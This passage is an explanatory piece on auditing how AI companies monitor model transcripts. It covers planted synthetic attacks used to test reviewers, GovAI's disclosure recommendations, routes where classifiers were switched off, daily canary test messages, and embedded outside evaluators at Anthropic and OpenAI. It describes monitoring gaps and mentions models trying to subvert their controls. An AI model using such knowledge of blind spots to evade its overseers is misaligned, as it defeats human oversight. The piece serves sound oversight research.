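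Testing reviewers with planted attacks takes time away from reviewing real transcripts. If Anthropic's researchers read about 50 transcripts a week and 45 planted attacks reached them at once, they would have time for only about five real transcripts that week. Spread over a year, the same attacks would average less than one a week and would be harder to recognise as a test.

### What GovAI wants companies to publish

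GovAI concluded in 2026 that outsiders could not judge how well offline monitoring works from what AI companies had published. As far as it knew, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published anything about it. Anthropic reported how often its monitors flagged synthetic attacks, but not how often the whole pipeline brought those attacks to a person's attention. The test with five transcripts is a partial exception, but it is too small to change the conclusion. GovAI also gave little weight to OpenAI's finding that its monitor caught everything employees had reported, since the cases employees report may be the obvious ones.

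GovAI recommends that companies:

1. report what fraction of model outputs they monitor in each type of deployment;
2. report what fraction of synthetic attacks the pipeline sends to human review;
3. report what fraction of those the reviewers escalate;
4. report the time between an attack and its detection;
5. make synthetic attacks resemble the attacks a real model might attempt.

If the synthetic attacks are realistic, multiplying the first three figures gives a rough estimate of the share of attacks caught. Anthropic already publishes its sampling rates for different kinds of traffic, which are close to the first figure. The second and third would be easy to produce, since the company only has to follow its planted attacks to the end.

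The fourth figure affects how much harm an attack does before anyone stops it. Pistillo and colleagues describe an OpenAI incident in which the monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. They would count the time until someone fixes the problem, which GovAI's wording leaves out. Delays could also grow sharply in a crisis. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and reviewers kept to 50 a week, clearing them would take almost two years, though a company would presumably reassign staff.

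The fifth recommendation is the hardest to follow or verify, because no one has a collection of real attacks by a scheming model for comparison. Reading a random sample of unflagged transcripts, which GovAI's list does not include, would partly make up for this. It can reveal kinds of misbehaviour that the people who write synthetic attacks never thought of, if the behaviour is common enough to appear in the sample.

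### Whether the check ran at all

Some of the largest gaps in coverage arose because the check was off, as on Anthropic's contractor platforms, not because its recall was low. A company can find such gaps without judging whether any transcript is harmful.

Measuring what the checks miss begins with a list of every route by which someone can reach a model: the public apps, the API, cloud partners, contractor platforms, evaluation environments and employees' own tools. Technical records are a better basis for the list than staff's beliefs. Anthropic's first search of its evaluation runs in July 2026 missed an incident because of mistaken staff beliefs.

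For each route, the company can then compare how many exchanges the model's servers recorded with how many the classifier scored. If the servers recorded 100 million and the classifier scored 97 million, the company needs to explain the other three million. The counts have to come from separate systems, because a fault that switches off the classifier may also stop it from counting.

Test cases provide a more direct check. Makers of virus scanners agreed on a harmless file, the EICAR test file, that every scanner should report as a virus, so anyone can check whether a scanner is running. A company can send a similar harmless test message down every route to its models each day and raise an alarm if the classifier doesn't flag it. One message is enough on a route where the check should run every time. On a route where the monitor reads a random 0.2% of messages, it would take about 1,500 test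 messages for a 95% chance that the monitor reads at least one.

Separate switches for logging and blocking would also help, and so would expiry dates on exemptions. Renewal can become a formality, so the person who approves it should have to see who has used the exemption since the last approval.

Annobin is a working example of such an audit. It is a set of tools that records how a compiler built each part of a program and then checks the finished file. Sourceware's *The stack-prot test* describes Annobin's test for stack canaries, which requires the compiler's strong rule. A program can fail because its builders chose a rule that was too weak or deliberately turned the protection off. It can also fail with the message that "only some functions" are protected.

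That last result matters because developers assemble programs from parts that different people may have compiled with different settings. An audit that only looked for a canary somewhere in the file would pass a program with just one protected part. An AI company makes the same mistake if it sees a classifier receiving a lot of traffic and concludes that every route is sending traffic to it.

The annobin test confirms that the compiler applied the strong rule throughout the program. A program can pass without a canary in every function, because the rule exempts most functions. The documentation advises against ever waiving a failure, but users can skip the test, so somebody also has to confirm that it ran.

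### Who can look

A company's own staff can do all of this, but outsiders then have to trust the results. Since autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) lists what such evaluators can do, including verifying that a company keeps its safety commitments and finding its blind spots. It also acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what evaluators may see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Evaluators also lack a standard method. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, said that validated methods for monitoring AI systems after release were still at an early stage.

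In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the team has six members and Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic can still require redactions, on the grounds that some information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive.

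OpenAI's programme began in November with four organisations. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published by OpenAI, lists monitoring systems among the subjects they will evaluate. The terms are narrower than Anthropic's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than that.

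Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' controls, including during internal use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site project to review OpenAI's internal alignment tests. A team reviewing those tests could do excellent work without finding an unmonitored route.

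OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication. But Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that OpenAI has agreed to let the team publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. This right is particularly useful for measuring coverage, because readers at least know where the gaps in an audit are if evaluators may say which systems they were not allowed to examine.

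METR's first major report from inside Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows how much redaction can remove. According to the report, METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. The report is about how far AI has sped up Anthropic's research, but an audit of monitoring would face the same problem. Pistillo and colleagues add that a planned verification of how much computing power Anthropic devotes to safety was dropped partway through the project.

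An audit of coverage might need less redaction. Evaluators could publish how many unflagged transcripts they read, how many were harmful and how many planted attacks reached a reviewer, without quoting a transcript or revealing how Anthropic trains its models. Coverage figures for individual routes would be more sensitive.

Even lawmakers have not been able to see what METR saw. In November, a committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. On December 4, White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, declined but accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that commercial sensitivity was no reason to refuse a confidential copy, and asked for one by December 11.
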